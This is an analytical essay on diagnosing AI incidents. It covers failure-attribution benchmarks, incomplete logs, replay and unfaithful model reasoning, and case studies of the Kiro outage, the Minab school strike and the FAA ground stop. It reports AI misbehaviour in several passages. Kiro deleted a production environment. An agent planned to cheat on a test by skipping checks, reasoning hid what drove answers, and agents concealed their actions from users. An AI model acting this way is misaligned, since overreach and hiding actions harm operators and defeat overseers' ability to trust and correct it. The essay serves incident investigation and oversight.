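Researchers usually use Who&When, a set of 184 failure logs, to measure how well AI systems can diagnose the failures of other AI systems. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) describes the logs as coming from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%.

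Later methods are much more accurate. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model map which steps used information from which earlier ones before it decided which agent and step were at fault. It identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%, but the way they pooled the logs makes the comparison with 2025 inexact. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) identified the right step in 55.2% of cases for automatically generated systems but only 29.3% for hand-built ones.

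If a board had no other evidence, a 52.7% success rate would barely meet the balance of probabilities. The agent's 72.3% is close to the 73.4% that American judges associated with clear and convincing evidence. These averages include easy and hard cases, so a particular diagnosis may deserve more or less confidence. The tests are also easier than the triage case in one respect, because the investigator already knows that the AI system failed and doesn't have to consider whether a nurse did.

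Human investigators do not always agree on the decisive step either. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement among three annotators on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120 steps.

Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed runs of customer-service agents and looked for an action after which success was impossible. They found one in only 66 runs (11%). In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed over the task while it could still have succeeded. Software that fails to flag a blank field makes a similar omission, because it could have flagged the field at any point before the nurse read the ranking. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* adds that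 many failures have several plausible causes, and that benchmarks which accept only one understate how well AI investigators perform.

### What missing records do to a diagnosis

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how incomplete logs affect the diagnosis of failures. They collected 220 failed runs with full records and gave an AI investigator different amounts of information about them. With the full records, it correctly identified the decisive step in 30% of cases and the responsible component in 66%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 17% and 54%. The researchers also judged that developers could not reliably diagnose at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because those logs contain only what the agents produced.

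Zhu and Pu removed log data more selectively. In their synthetic runs, one component picked the wrong record and later components processed it correctly, so the damage appeared several steps after the mistake. With full logs, five leading models located the origin in 34% to 97% of cases. With only basic metadata, the models still recognised nearly every failure, but none located the origin in more than 0.5% of cases. In 98% of their answers, they chose the later step where the damage became visible. In the triage case, that step could easily be the nurse's decision to follow the ranking.

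The most valuable record was the content of the faulty decision. In the main test, none of the models found the origin without it, even when every other type of record was available.

Zhu and Pu also built pairs of runs with different origins but identical visible records, and told the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient when it did not single out one origin. No model named an origin when the records were sparse, but when the records looked rich, the models did so in 12.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Telling the models to eliminate rival explanations before answering helped three of them and made no difference to the other two. A half-complete log that looks thorough may therefore be more misleading than an obviously poor one, at least for an AI investigator.

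### Running the system again

With ordinary software, engineers can often repeat a failure by entering the same data. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same patient might rank ninth on one run and second on the next. Even with the randomness switched off, results can vary because computers round the results of long calculations, and the rounding can depend on how a server groups requests. A tiny difference can change one word and everything the model writes after it. The vendor may also have updated the model without telling anyone, or the hospital may have corrected the patient's notes since he died.

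Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show how a replay can look more reliable than it is. They saved 24 moments from runs in which tools failed at random, then restored five copies of each and let them continue. The five copies always agreed, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the computer's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original.

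That experiment used no AI model, and the task's final result was the same in every run, so the differences would not necessarily change a verdict. But it does show that agreement among several replays is poor evidence that any of them matches what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a vendor's servers.

Investigators can still learn a lot from replays that are not exact, provided they have the right version and the original inputs. Suppose engineers run the man's case 500 times with the blood pressure blank and 500 times with a dangerously low reading filled in. The software ranks him too low in 400 of the first set and 20 of the second. If filling in the reading never makes a ranking worse, the chance that the blank field was responsible for his low ranking is

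(400 − 20) ÷ 400 = 95%.

That is more than the 90.1% that American judges attached to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The figures are invented, but they show that a high standard can be met even when a model behaves randomly.

The calculation is useless if the engineers test the wrong version. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* therefore calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record of which model, settings and retrieved data produced each output. So far, re-running has helped AI investigators only modestly. When Chen and colleagues let their AI investigator repeat parts of a run to check its hypotheses, its accuracy in identifying the decisive step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

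### The model's own account

Investigators can use a model's written reasoning to decide where to look. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked three AI judges to find planted errors in the runs of an agent that played text games. Without the agent's reasoning, the judges' accuracy fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a coding test by skipping some of the checks.

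A model's written reasoning may leave out whatever produced its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Both experiments used models that are now old, but training can also create the problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a 2025 finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the behaviour.

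A line in the triage log that reads "blood pressure normal" is good evidence that the model output those words, but weaker evidence that they determined the ranking. Engineers could test their effect by changing the line, letting the run continue and checking whether the patient's place in the ranking changes.

An apology or explanation that the model gives afterwards is even weaker evidence. If the manager asks the agent the next morning why it ranked the man ninth, the model writes a new answer from whatever text is available to it. It generally has no record of the calculations behind the original ranking. A leading question may produce a confession, because developers train models partly on what users like to hear. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o excessively agreeable.

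Models are also poor at spotting mistakes in text that appears to be their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

### What stays open in the triage case

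Each record that the server overwrote leaves a different explanation possible, though another source can sometimes fill the gap.

| Missing record | Explanation that stays open | What else might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions told the model to treat missing values as normal | The vendor's archive of earlier versions |
| User input | Somebody typed in a false reading | The memory of the blood pressure monitor |
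| Retrieved documents | The model read another patient's notes | The edit and access history of the hospital's records |
| Tool calls | The risk calculator failed and the agent carried on without it | The calculator's own log |
| Model version | A recent update changed how the software ranks back pain | The vendor's release records |
| Sampling settings | The low ranking was a rare product of chance | Repeated runs at each plausible setting |
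| Written reasoning | The model registered the blank field and discounted it | Runs with the field blank and filled in |

Some of these gaps matter less to the nurse than others. Bad instructions, a failed calculator and a faulty update would all be system faults. If investigators gave each of them a 30% chance and everything else 10%, they could be 90% sure that the system was at fault even though no single explanation was more likely than not. The hospital could then no longer claim that the software had worked, though the vendor's engineers still would not know what to repair.

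*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that, on hand-built systems, GPT-4o named the responsible agent in about 60% of cases but the decisive step in only 7%. It is therefore easier to determine with high certainty whether the system was at fault than which part of it failed.

### Testing the investigators

Blind trials could show how certain investigators can realistically be. They would work like the planted-fault experiment for measuring the catch rate, but would also include cases where the software was sound and cases where a person made the fatal mistake. Investigators would either name a cause and state how sure they were, or report that they could not determine the cause from the evidence.

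If investigators are right about nine times in ten when they say they are 90% sure, a board could reasonably ask for that level of certainty. By the 3/n rule, 30 such findings without a mistake would show, with 95% confidence, that the investigators are wrong less than about 10% of the time. If investigators are often wrong when they are confident, a board should not blame anyone based on their opinion that the software worked.

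*Who&When Pro* already offers AI investigators something similar. It replayed successful runs up to a chosen point and then injected an error, producing 12,326 failures with known causes. On 300 of these failures, Deng and colleagues' method identified the right step in 80.3% of cases, far more than on Who&When, but the right kind of error in only 41.0%.

The higher score may partly reflect clues that the injection left behind. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting program that examined each step in isolation. In the two systems that recorded their reasoning, it found between 95% and 100% of the injected errors. On a different benchmark, a similar program found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of those that agents had made on their own.

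A trial that relied on planted faults could therefore make investigators look much better at finding causes than they would be after a real death. Trials should include natural failures whose causes engineers have confirmed by correcting one thing and rerunning the system. The organisers should also test a simple program on the cases first and discard any it can solve without reconstructing what happened.

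## How first verdicts have fared in AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

Companies and officials often say whether an AI system was to blame long before anyone has tested the investigators or finished the investigation. Comparing these early statements with later evidence gives a rough idea of how far to trust such statements. In three prominent incidents since December 2025, a company or government officials said early on that AI was not the cause.

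Such statements often come from a party with something to lose. Readers can weigh its denial as they would a clean log, by asking how often the party would have admitted a fault if there had been one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI system contributed to an incident, and that the company selling it would admit a real contribution this early only 10% of the time. Its denial lowers the chance to 47%. If an independent laboratory would detect a real contribution 90% of the time, its finding of no contribution lowers the chance from 50% to 9%. These figures are invented and assume that neither the company nor the laboratory ever blames an AI system that played no part. A company can make its denial more useful by publishing evidence that outsiders can check, so that they rely less on its candour.

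### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025 Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, failed for 13 hours in one of AWS's 39 regions. The outage mainly affected China. On 19 February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that engineers had asked Kiro to make some changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

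Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It added that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". The statement included no logs, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion.

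Both accounts can be true. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the broad permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. Under the ATSB's test, the permissions and the choice of repair would both be contributing factors, because the outage would probably not have happened if either had been absent. The accounts differ over which to call the cause, with the Financial Times emphasising the deletion and Amazon the permissions that allowed it.

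As Amazon points out, other tools could also cause an outage like this, but using AI may still have made it more likely. Suppose engineers with the same permissions would delete the environment once in 1,000 attempts at this job, and Kiro once in 50. The problem "could occur" either way, but using Kiro would make it 20 times more likely. Amazon could measure the real difference by giving the job to engineers and to the same version of Kiro on a copy of the environment. It apparently hasn't published such a comparison.

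The label "user error" also doesn't identify who made the error. The engineer who started Kiro may not have set the permissions. TechTarget quotes Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the health technology company Veradigm, who said nobody should have that much access to live systems without peer review, with or without AI. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for such access, which suggests it saw a weakness in its own procedures as well as an individual's mistake. Amazon's leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use for its AI coding tool, according to Engadget. A safety investigator would ask whether that goal encouraged engineers to give Kiro risky jobs, though nobody has shown that it did.

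Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, so it has a commercial reason to say the agent was not at fault. But it also had the records and about two months to study them, while the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Amazon has also blamed its own software, attributing a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation. Its account of the permissions is therefore believable, but its claim that AI was not a cause needs evidence about what Kiro did, and Amazon has not supplied any.

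Amazon employees told the Financial Times that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Incident records could settle this disagreement, though not the one over causes.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) puts the deaths at more than 150, including at least 123 children. The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door.

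President Trump said on 7 March that Iran was responsible for the strike. Four days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which was running the war, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators had considered whether AI models or other software were to blame, but officials said the error was probably human and unlikely to have been caused by new technology.

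Albergotti (2026) gave a fuller version of the argument on 18 March in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The base was a fixed site that had probably been on an American target list for years, while the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Human analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. AI might well have noticed them. Albergotti concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong.

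The officials' admission that the missile was American is more credible because contradicting the president was risky. Clearing the technology carried no such risk, so that claim deserves less credit. The investigators also did not yet know how the old data had reached Central Command or why nobody had checked it, so they could hardly judge what part AI had played in the checking. The word "unlikely" at least left room for new evidence, which Albergotti's headline did not. On the ATSB's scale, "unlikely" would mean a probability below 33%, although the officials gave no figure.

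Bloomberg published a different account on 18 September, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Torpey, they described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and overreliance on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-powered targeting platform.

American databases still listed the compound as a military site, although builders had apparently finished walling off the school by 2017. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day of strikes. Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is not clear why.

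The officials also described conditions that made a human check less likely. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90% over several years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. Nobody on those teams reviewed the site before the launch.

This account is consistent with much of the March version. The data was old, and people failed to check it. But one of the human errors was trusting an AI system to do something it apparently could not do, so "humans, not AI" is a poor description of what happened. That description also leaves out Maven's interface, which may have encouraged the mistake if it presented old records the same way as fresh ones. The Pentagon has not released anything showing what the users saw.

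No one outside the investigation can tell whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The false record existed independently of Maven, and officers working from a paper list could have chosen the same building. But Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and slower work might have given someone time to look at a recent image. The public evidence supports the claim that officials consider overreliance on Maven a contributing factor, but it does not prove that AI caused the strike or that the software malfunctioned.

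Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data. That may settle who was responsible for correcting the record, but a system can give a dangerous recommendation no matter who supplied the data.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. American courts generally do not accept later repairs as proof of an earlier defect, partly because doing so would discourage companies from making repairs. However, the changes show that it was technically possible to add these checks within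 months.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets by itself and that commanders make the decisions, but Maven could still have influenced those decisions. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials had described Maven as more than a filing system, and that the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

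Bloomberg's sources call for the same caution as the officials who spoke in March, because they too were unnamed, and people inside the military may prefer criticism of a contractor's software to criticism of their commanders. Publishing the review would help. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted the head of Central Command as saying that the investigation was "coming to an end". By 13 July, lawmakers were demanding its findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had apparently still not published it by early December.

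In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, American forces had acted recklessly and had not done everything feasible to verify the target. UN missions use the "reasonable grounds" standard to decide whether a case warrants further investigation or prosecution, and it is well below what a criminal court needs to convict.

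The mission's conclusion does not depend on Maven's role, because the laws of war require an attacker to verify a target whatever software it uses. A court trying an individual officer would need to know more, including what Maven had displayed. Otherwise it could blame that officer alone for a failure to which many people and at least two databases contributed.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

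At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November 2026, radar and radio links became unstable at 17 of the 22 American centres that control high-altitude flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide until 8:15 p.m. Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that, by the FAA's count, airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, although the halt did not directly cause every cancellation.

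Suspicion fell on SMART, the FAA's new $875 million planning system, which uses AI to predict congestion and suggest routes. The FAA had extended it nationwide three days earlier. ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026) noted that House Democrats had asked for an audit in October, partly because they feared SMART might invent safety-critical information.

Officials cleared the SMART AI system of causing the nationwide ground stop the same evening. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference but were still investigating. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy went further, saying there was "no possible way" SMART could have affected what happened. He said it only makes recommendations and has no connection to STARS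 or ERAM, the systems that process radar and flight data for controllers. Air Space Intelligence, the startup that designed SMART, also denied that its product was responsible.

Duffy and the startup both had an interest in protecting a system that the government had unveiled in September. Duffy also did not yet know the root cause, but his argument didn't require him to. If a system has no path to the equipment that failed, investigators can rule it out before they find the cause. The lack of a path is better evidence than a clean log, because it doesn't depend on whether a fault would have left a trace.

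Duffy's argument had a gap. The trouble was in the telecommunications network that carries data to the control centres, and a planning system can be separate from STARS and ERAM but still overload a network it shares with them. SMART combines about 200 streams of data, and in his reported answer Duffy did not say whether any of them used that network. Mullin's more cautious statement better fitted the evidence available that evening.

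Later findings pointed to another source. The FAA said that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded the network. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) reported that investigators traced the surge to two possible locations, a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilised after the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blocked traffic from both. This is close to an experimental test of the suspected source, and it leaves little of the problem to attribute to SMART.

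The companies and the FAA still describe the cause differently. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. The next day FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation", according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026).

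*Kan. Congresswoman grills FAA boss on nationwide groundstop* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Great Bend Post, gives his account in more detail. Technicians failed to install a router at El Dorado on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, one of them forced the installation through, unaware of a fault in the main fibre line. The router then flooded the network through a backup copper line. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which makes the new router, says the router worked as the installer had configured it. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, adds that HPE denies making the router for which L3Harris has requested new software.

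These explanations are mostly compatible. A technician could have forced through a faulty setup, the new router could have followed its configuration exactly, and older routers could have failed to handle the result. HPE in effect said that its device did not malfunction, which does not show that it was safe to connect to this network. Sheldon Jacobson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told the Associated Press that the differing accounts may be an attempt to avoid liability.

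Calling it a "bad installation" could also put too much blame on the technician, who officials say is an experienced Air Force veteran. One installation in Arkansas should not be able to disrupt 17 control centres. Bedford himself said the incident had revealed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network, and he has taken full responsibility.

Officials point out that technicians had installed the same device at least 68 times without trouble. By the 3/n rule, 68 clean installations would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 4%. The record may not be entirely clean, because a router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also malfunctioned.

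The FAA had not announced a final root cause by early December. But none of the rival explanations involves SMART, so the officials who cleared it on the first evening were probably right.

### Why one early clearance has held up best

In September 2026, a similar dispute arose over whether an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a human failure. Calling it a human failure would not by itself rule out a system fault.

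The other three cases have enough on the public record for a comparison.

| Incident | Delay before the statement on AI | How sure it sounded | Reason offered | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro outage | About two months | Certain | Misconfigured permissions | Disputed, with no published independent finding |
| Minab strike | 11 days | "Unlikely" | Outdated data that people failed to check | Officials cite overreliance on Maven, but their review is unreleased |
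| Ground stop | A few hours | Certain, from Duffy | SMART had no connection to two control systems | Later findings support it, but the root cause is preliminary |

The fastest statement has held up best, so speed alone is a poor reason for distrust. Tone is also a weak guide to accuracy. Duffy claimed more than he had shown but was probably right. The officials who spoke about Minab were cautious but left out something important. All three statements came from people with a stake in the answer.

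The AI system's place in the events matters more. The evidence suggests that SMART was not part of the chain of events that led to the ground stop, and engineers can check a claim like that quickly from network diagrams and traffic records. According to the reported accounts, Kiro was part of the chain that led to the outage, and Maven was part of the chain that led to the strike. Showing that either system made no difference requires evidence that the outage or the strike would probably have happened without it. That takes experiments or detailed records, so an early denial deserves much less weight in these cases.

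The wording of a denial can also make it seem broader than it is. If the vendor of the triage software writes to the hospital the next morning that "the system performed as configured", it has denied only a malfunction. The board should ask whether the vendor also examined the configuration and the ranking's influence on the nurse, and which records it used to do so.

### What it would take to measure an error rate

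These three cases are too few to show how often early clearances are wrong. Officials who were wrong 63% of the time would still be right three times in a row about 5% of the time, so even three correct statements would prove very little. None of the three incidents has a published final finding from an independent investigator, so nobody can yet properly check whether the statements were correct.

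These cases are not a random sample, because journalists pursue incidents that involve many deaths, a famous company or a leaked report. They are less likely to return to an ordinary incident in which a vendor blamed a user and everyone accepted it. If the vendor was wrong, the mistake may never come to light. The count should also include early statements that wrongly blamed AI, because a tendency to blame machines would need a different remedy.

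A register of first and final attributions would better show how first verdicts fare. Its staff would record every incident above a fixed level of harm before anyone knew how the investigation would end, much as medical researchers register trials before they have results. They would note who made the first statement and when, what interest that party had, how certain it claimed to be and what evidence it offered. They would also note whether the party denied that AI was involved, that AI malfunctioned or that AI contributed. Later they would add the final attribution, the standard of proof behind it and the records the investigators had seen. The final attribution should come from someone other than the party that made the first statement, which is one reason for proposals to create independent investigators.

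If about 10% of early clearances are wrong, the register would need around 140 completed investigations to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. If interested parties are wrong 20% of the time and disinterested ones 10%, it would need about 200 cases from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Unfinished cases would be the hardest to handle. Suppose the register contains 100 early clearances, and investigators later re-examine 40 of them and reverse 10. The error rate among the re-examined cases is 25%. Across all 100, it could be as low as 10% if the 60 unexamined clearances were all right, or as high as 70% if they were all wrong. The staff should therefore list a case like Minab as open until the review is published, and should not count the government's silence as confirmation of what officials said in March.

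## Who should investigate AI incidents, and to what standard

Nobody can properly check a first verdict until someone with no stake in it reaches a final verdict. In the recent cases, Amazon, the Pentagon and the FAA have mostly investigated themselves. In the triage case, the hospital would review the man's death with technical help from the vendor.

Proposals for independent investigators focus on who the investigators should be and which records they could demand. None of the main proposals appears to state how sure investigators must be before they name a cause or rule one out.

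### An NTSB for AI

The most popular model for investigating AI incidents is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), whose investigators can visit a crash site, read flight logs and maintenance records, and interview staff (*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, 2025). *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems in use, treats the NTSB's separation from the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes the safety rules, as essential. Without that separation, it argues, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. It also favours separating reports from liability, so that honest reporting does not add to a company's legal troubles.

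*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes combining investigation and regulation in a single American agency, which could obtain all the information it needs to find a root cause and then force AI providers to adopt the security changes it recommends. This could get a dangerous system fixed sooner. But companies would probably treat an investigator who can impose expensive changes as an opponent, and the agency might have to investigate an incident that its own changes had caused. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead calls for an independent board to investigate the root causes of significant incidents.

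American lawmakers and policy groups have begun to take up the idea. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes an investigation framework that the Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, designed for Utah. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties in Congress had proposed such a board.

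The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to examine major hacks, shows how little an investigative body can do without legal powers and protection. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were studying Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

A new board would also need staff. According to the NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, the agency had 416 employees in September 2025, down from a high of 445 in the 2024 financial year. An AI board of that size would have to leave most hospital deaths to other investigators.

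### Britain's vehicle inspectors

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for inspectors with much stronger powers, though only for incidents involving vehicles approved to drive themselves. An inspector can require anyone to hand over information or to leave evidence undisturbed. The inspector can also search premises, operate computers and seize equipment with a warrant, or without one in an emergency. Anyone who obstructs the investigation can go to prison for up to two years. Inspectors can require the police to let them interview a criminal suspect first.

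The inspectors' job does not include establishing blame or liability. Their reports may contain findings from which readers could infer blame, but must not express an opinion on it.

The inspectors' independence is less secure than their access to evidence, because they are civil servants appointed by the transport secretary. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence from December 2025, the government promises that they will act independently, as Britain's air, marine and rail investigators do within the same department. The inspectors will make non-binding recommendations. A separate regulator will decide whether to fine a company or suspend a vehicle's authorisation, and it will not be able to obtain the inspectors' evidence.

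The Act requires inspectors to "try to determine what caused" an incident but doesn't specify how sure they must be. Ministers could add a standard in the regulations on inspectors' reports, which they were still developing when they published the call for evidence.

In England, the Health Services Safety Investigation Body examines patient safety. Ministers plan to move it into the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator. The government expects it to remain a distinct entity there and to keep conducting safety investigations, but the move would still put an investigator and a regulator in one organisation, which *Beyond Training* warns against.

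### Recorders

Even with a search warrant, investigators can only obtain logs that someone has kept. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots and autonomous systems with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store what the machine sensed and its relevant internal states, so that investigators could work out why it had acted as it did. Someone would still have to decide who may read the record and how much it proves.

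*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adapts the idea to AI agents. A company computes short digital fingerprints of selected logs, human approvals and system states, and stores them on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. If somebody later edits a log entry, its fingerprint no longer matches. According to the paper, this method does not identify the responsible operator. A fingerprint also cannot restore a deleted entry. In the triage case, fingerprints could show that nobody had edited the surviving half of the log, but not what the missing half contained.

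An agent might also interfere with its own recorder. The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including attempts to hide what they had done. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should treat monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. For triage software, that would mean writing the log to storage that neither the agent nor the ward's managers can erase.

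### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems specify minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The rules include no such list for triage software, so a vendor may be able to comply without recording how the software treated a blank field. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that governments require companies to retain key incident data and share it with investigators.

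Article 73 of the Act also requires providers to report a serious incident to national authorities when there is a causal link between the system and the incident, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. For a death, a suspected link is enough. The harm can be indirect, and the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 includes cases in which a doctor acts on a wrong output. The vendor therefore could not avoid reporting the man's death just because the nurse had made the final decision. If the software also counts as a medical device, the vendor would instead report the death under the EU's device rules, which require a report if a causal link is "reasonably possible".

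Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for those systems. The article will therefore have little practical effect before December 2027, or before 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most powerful models.

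| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with an established or reasonably likely link to a high-risk system | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
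| RAISE Act | A similar class of incidents | 72 hours |

California's definition covers loss of control over a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, if the result is death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can qualify before anyone is hurt, if its behaviour materially increases such a risk. One death after a bad ranking of patients in a waiting room would probably not have to be reported in either state.

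These thresholds determine when a company must report an incident, but they would be poor standards for deciding what caused the harm. Suppose vendors report 100 deaths, each with a 25% chance that the software contributed. If the estimates are right, the software contributed to about 25 of them, and a court that treated every report as proof of fault would be wrong about 75 times. If vendors instead reported only when fault was more likely than not, regulators would hear about none of the 100 deaths, including the roughly 25 to which the software contributed.

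The difference is even clearer for near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts as incidents. If the nurse had noticed the man turning grey and moved him to the front, there would have been no death to explain, but other hospitals would still have needed to know about the blank field.

The absence of a report does not rule out a software fault either. The vendor is the first to judge whether a link between the software and the incident is reasonably likely, so its silence deserves no more trust than an early denial. Even a vendor that reports an incident may not disclose the explanation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents but does not specifically require them to report their findings.

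European authorities can investigate for themselves by demanding documentation and datasets, inspecting premises without warning and, under certain conditions, reading source code. However, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that a regulator starts with only the reported outputs and whatever the company provides. By the time the regulator knows what to request, the most perishable evidence may be gone. Outside experts have less power. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the Act's scientific panel can raise an alert about a general-purpose model but cannot compel access to it.

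### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two leading developers now voluntarily give outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

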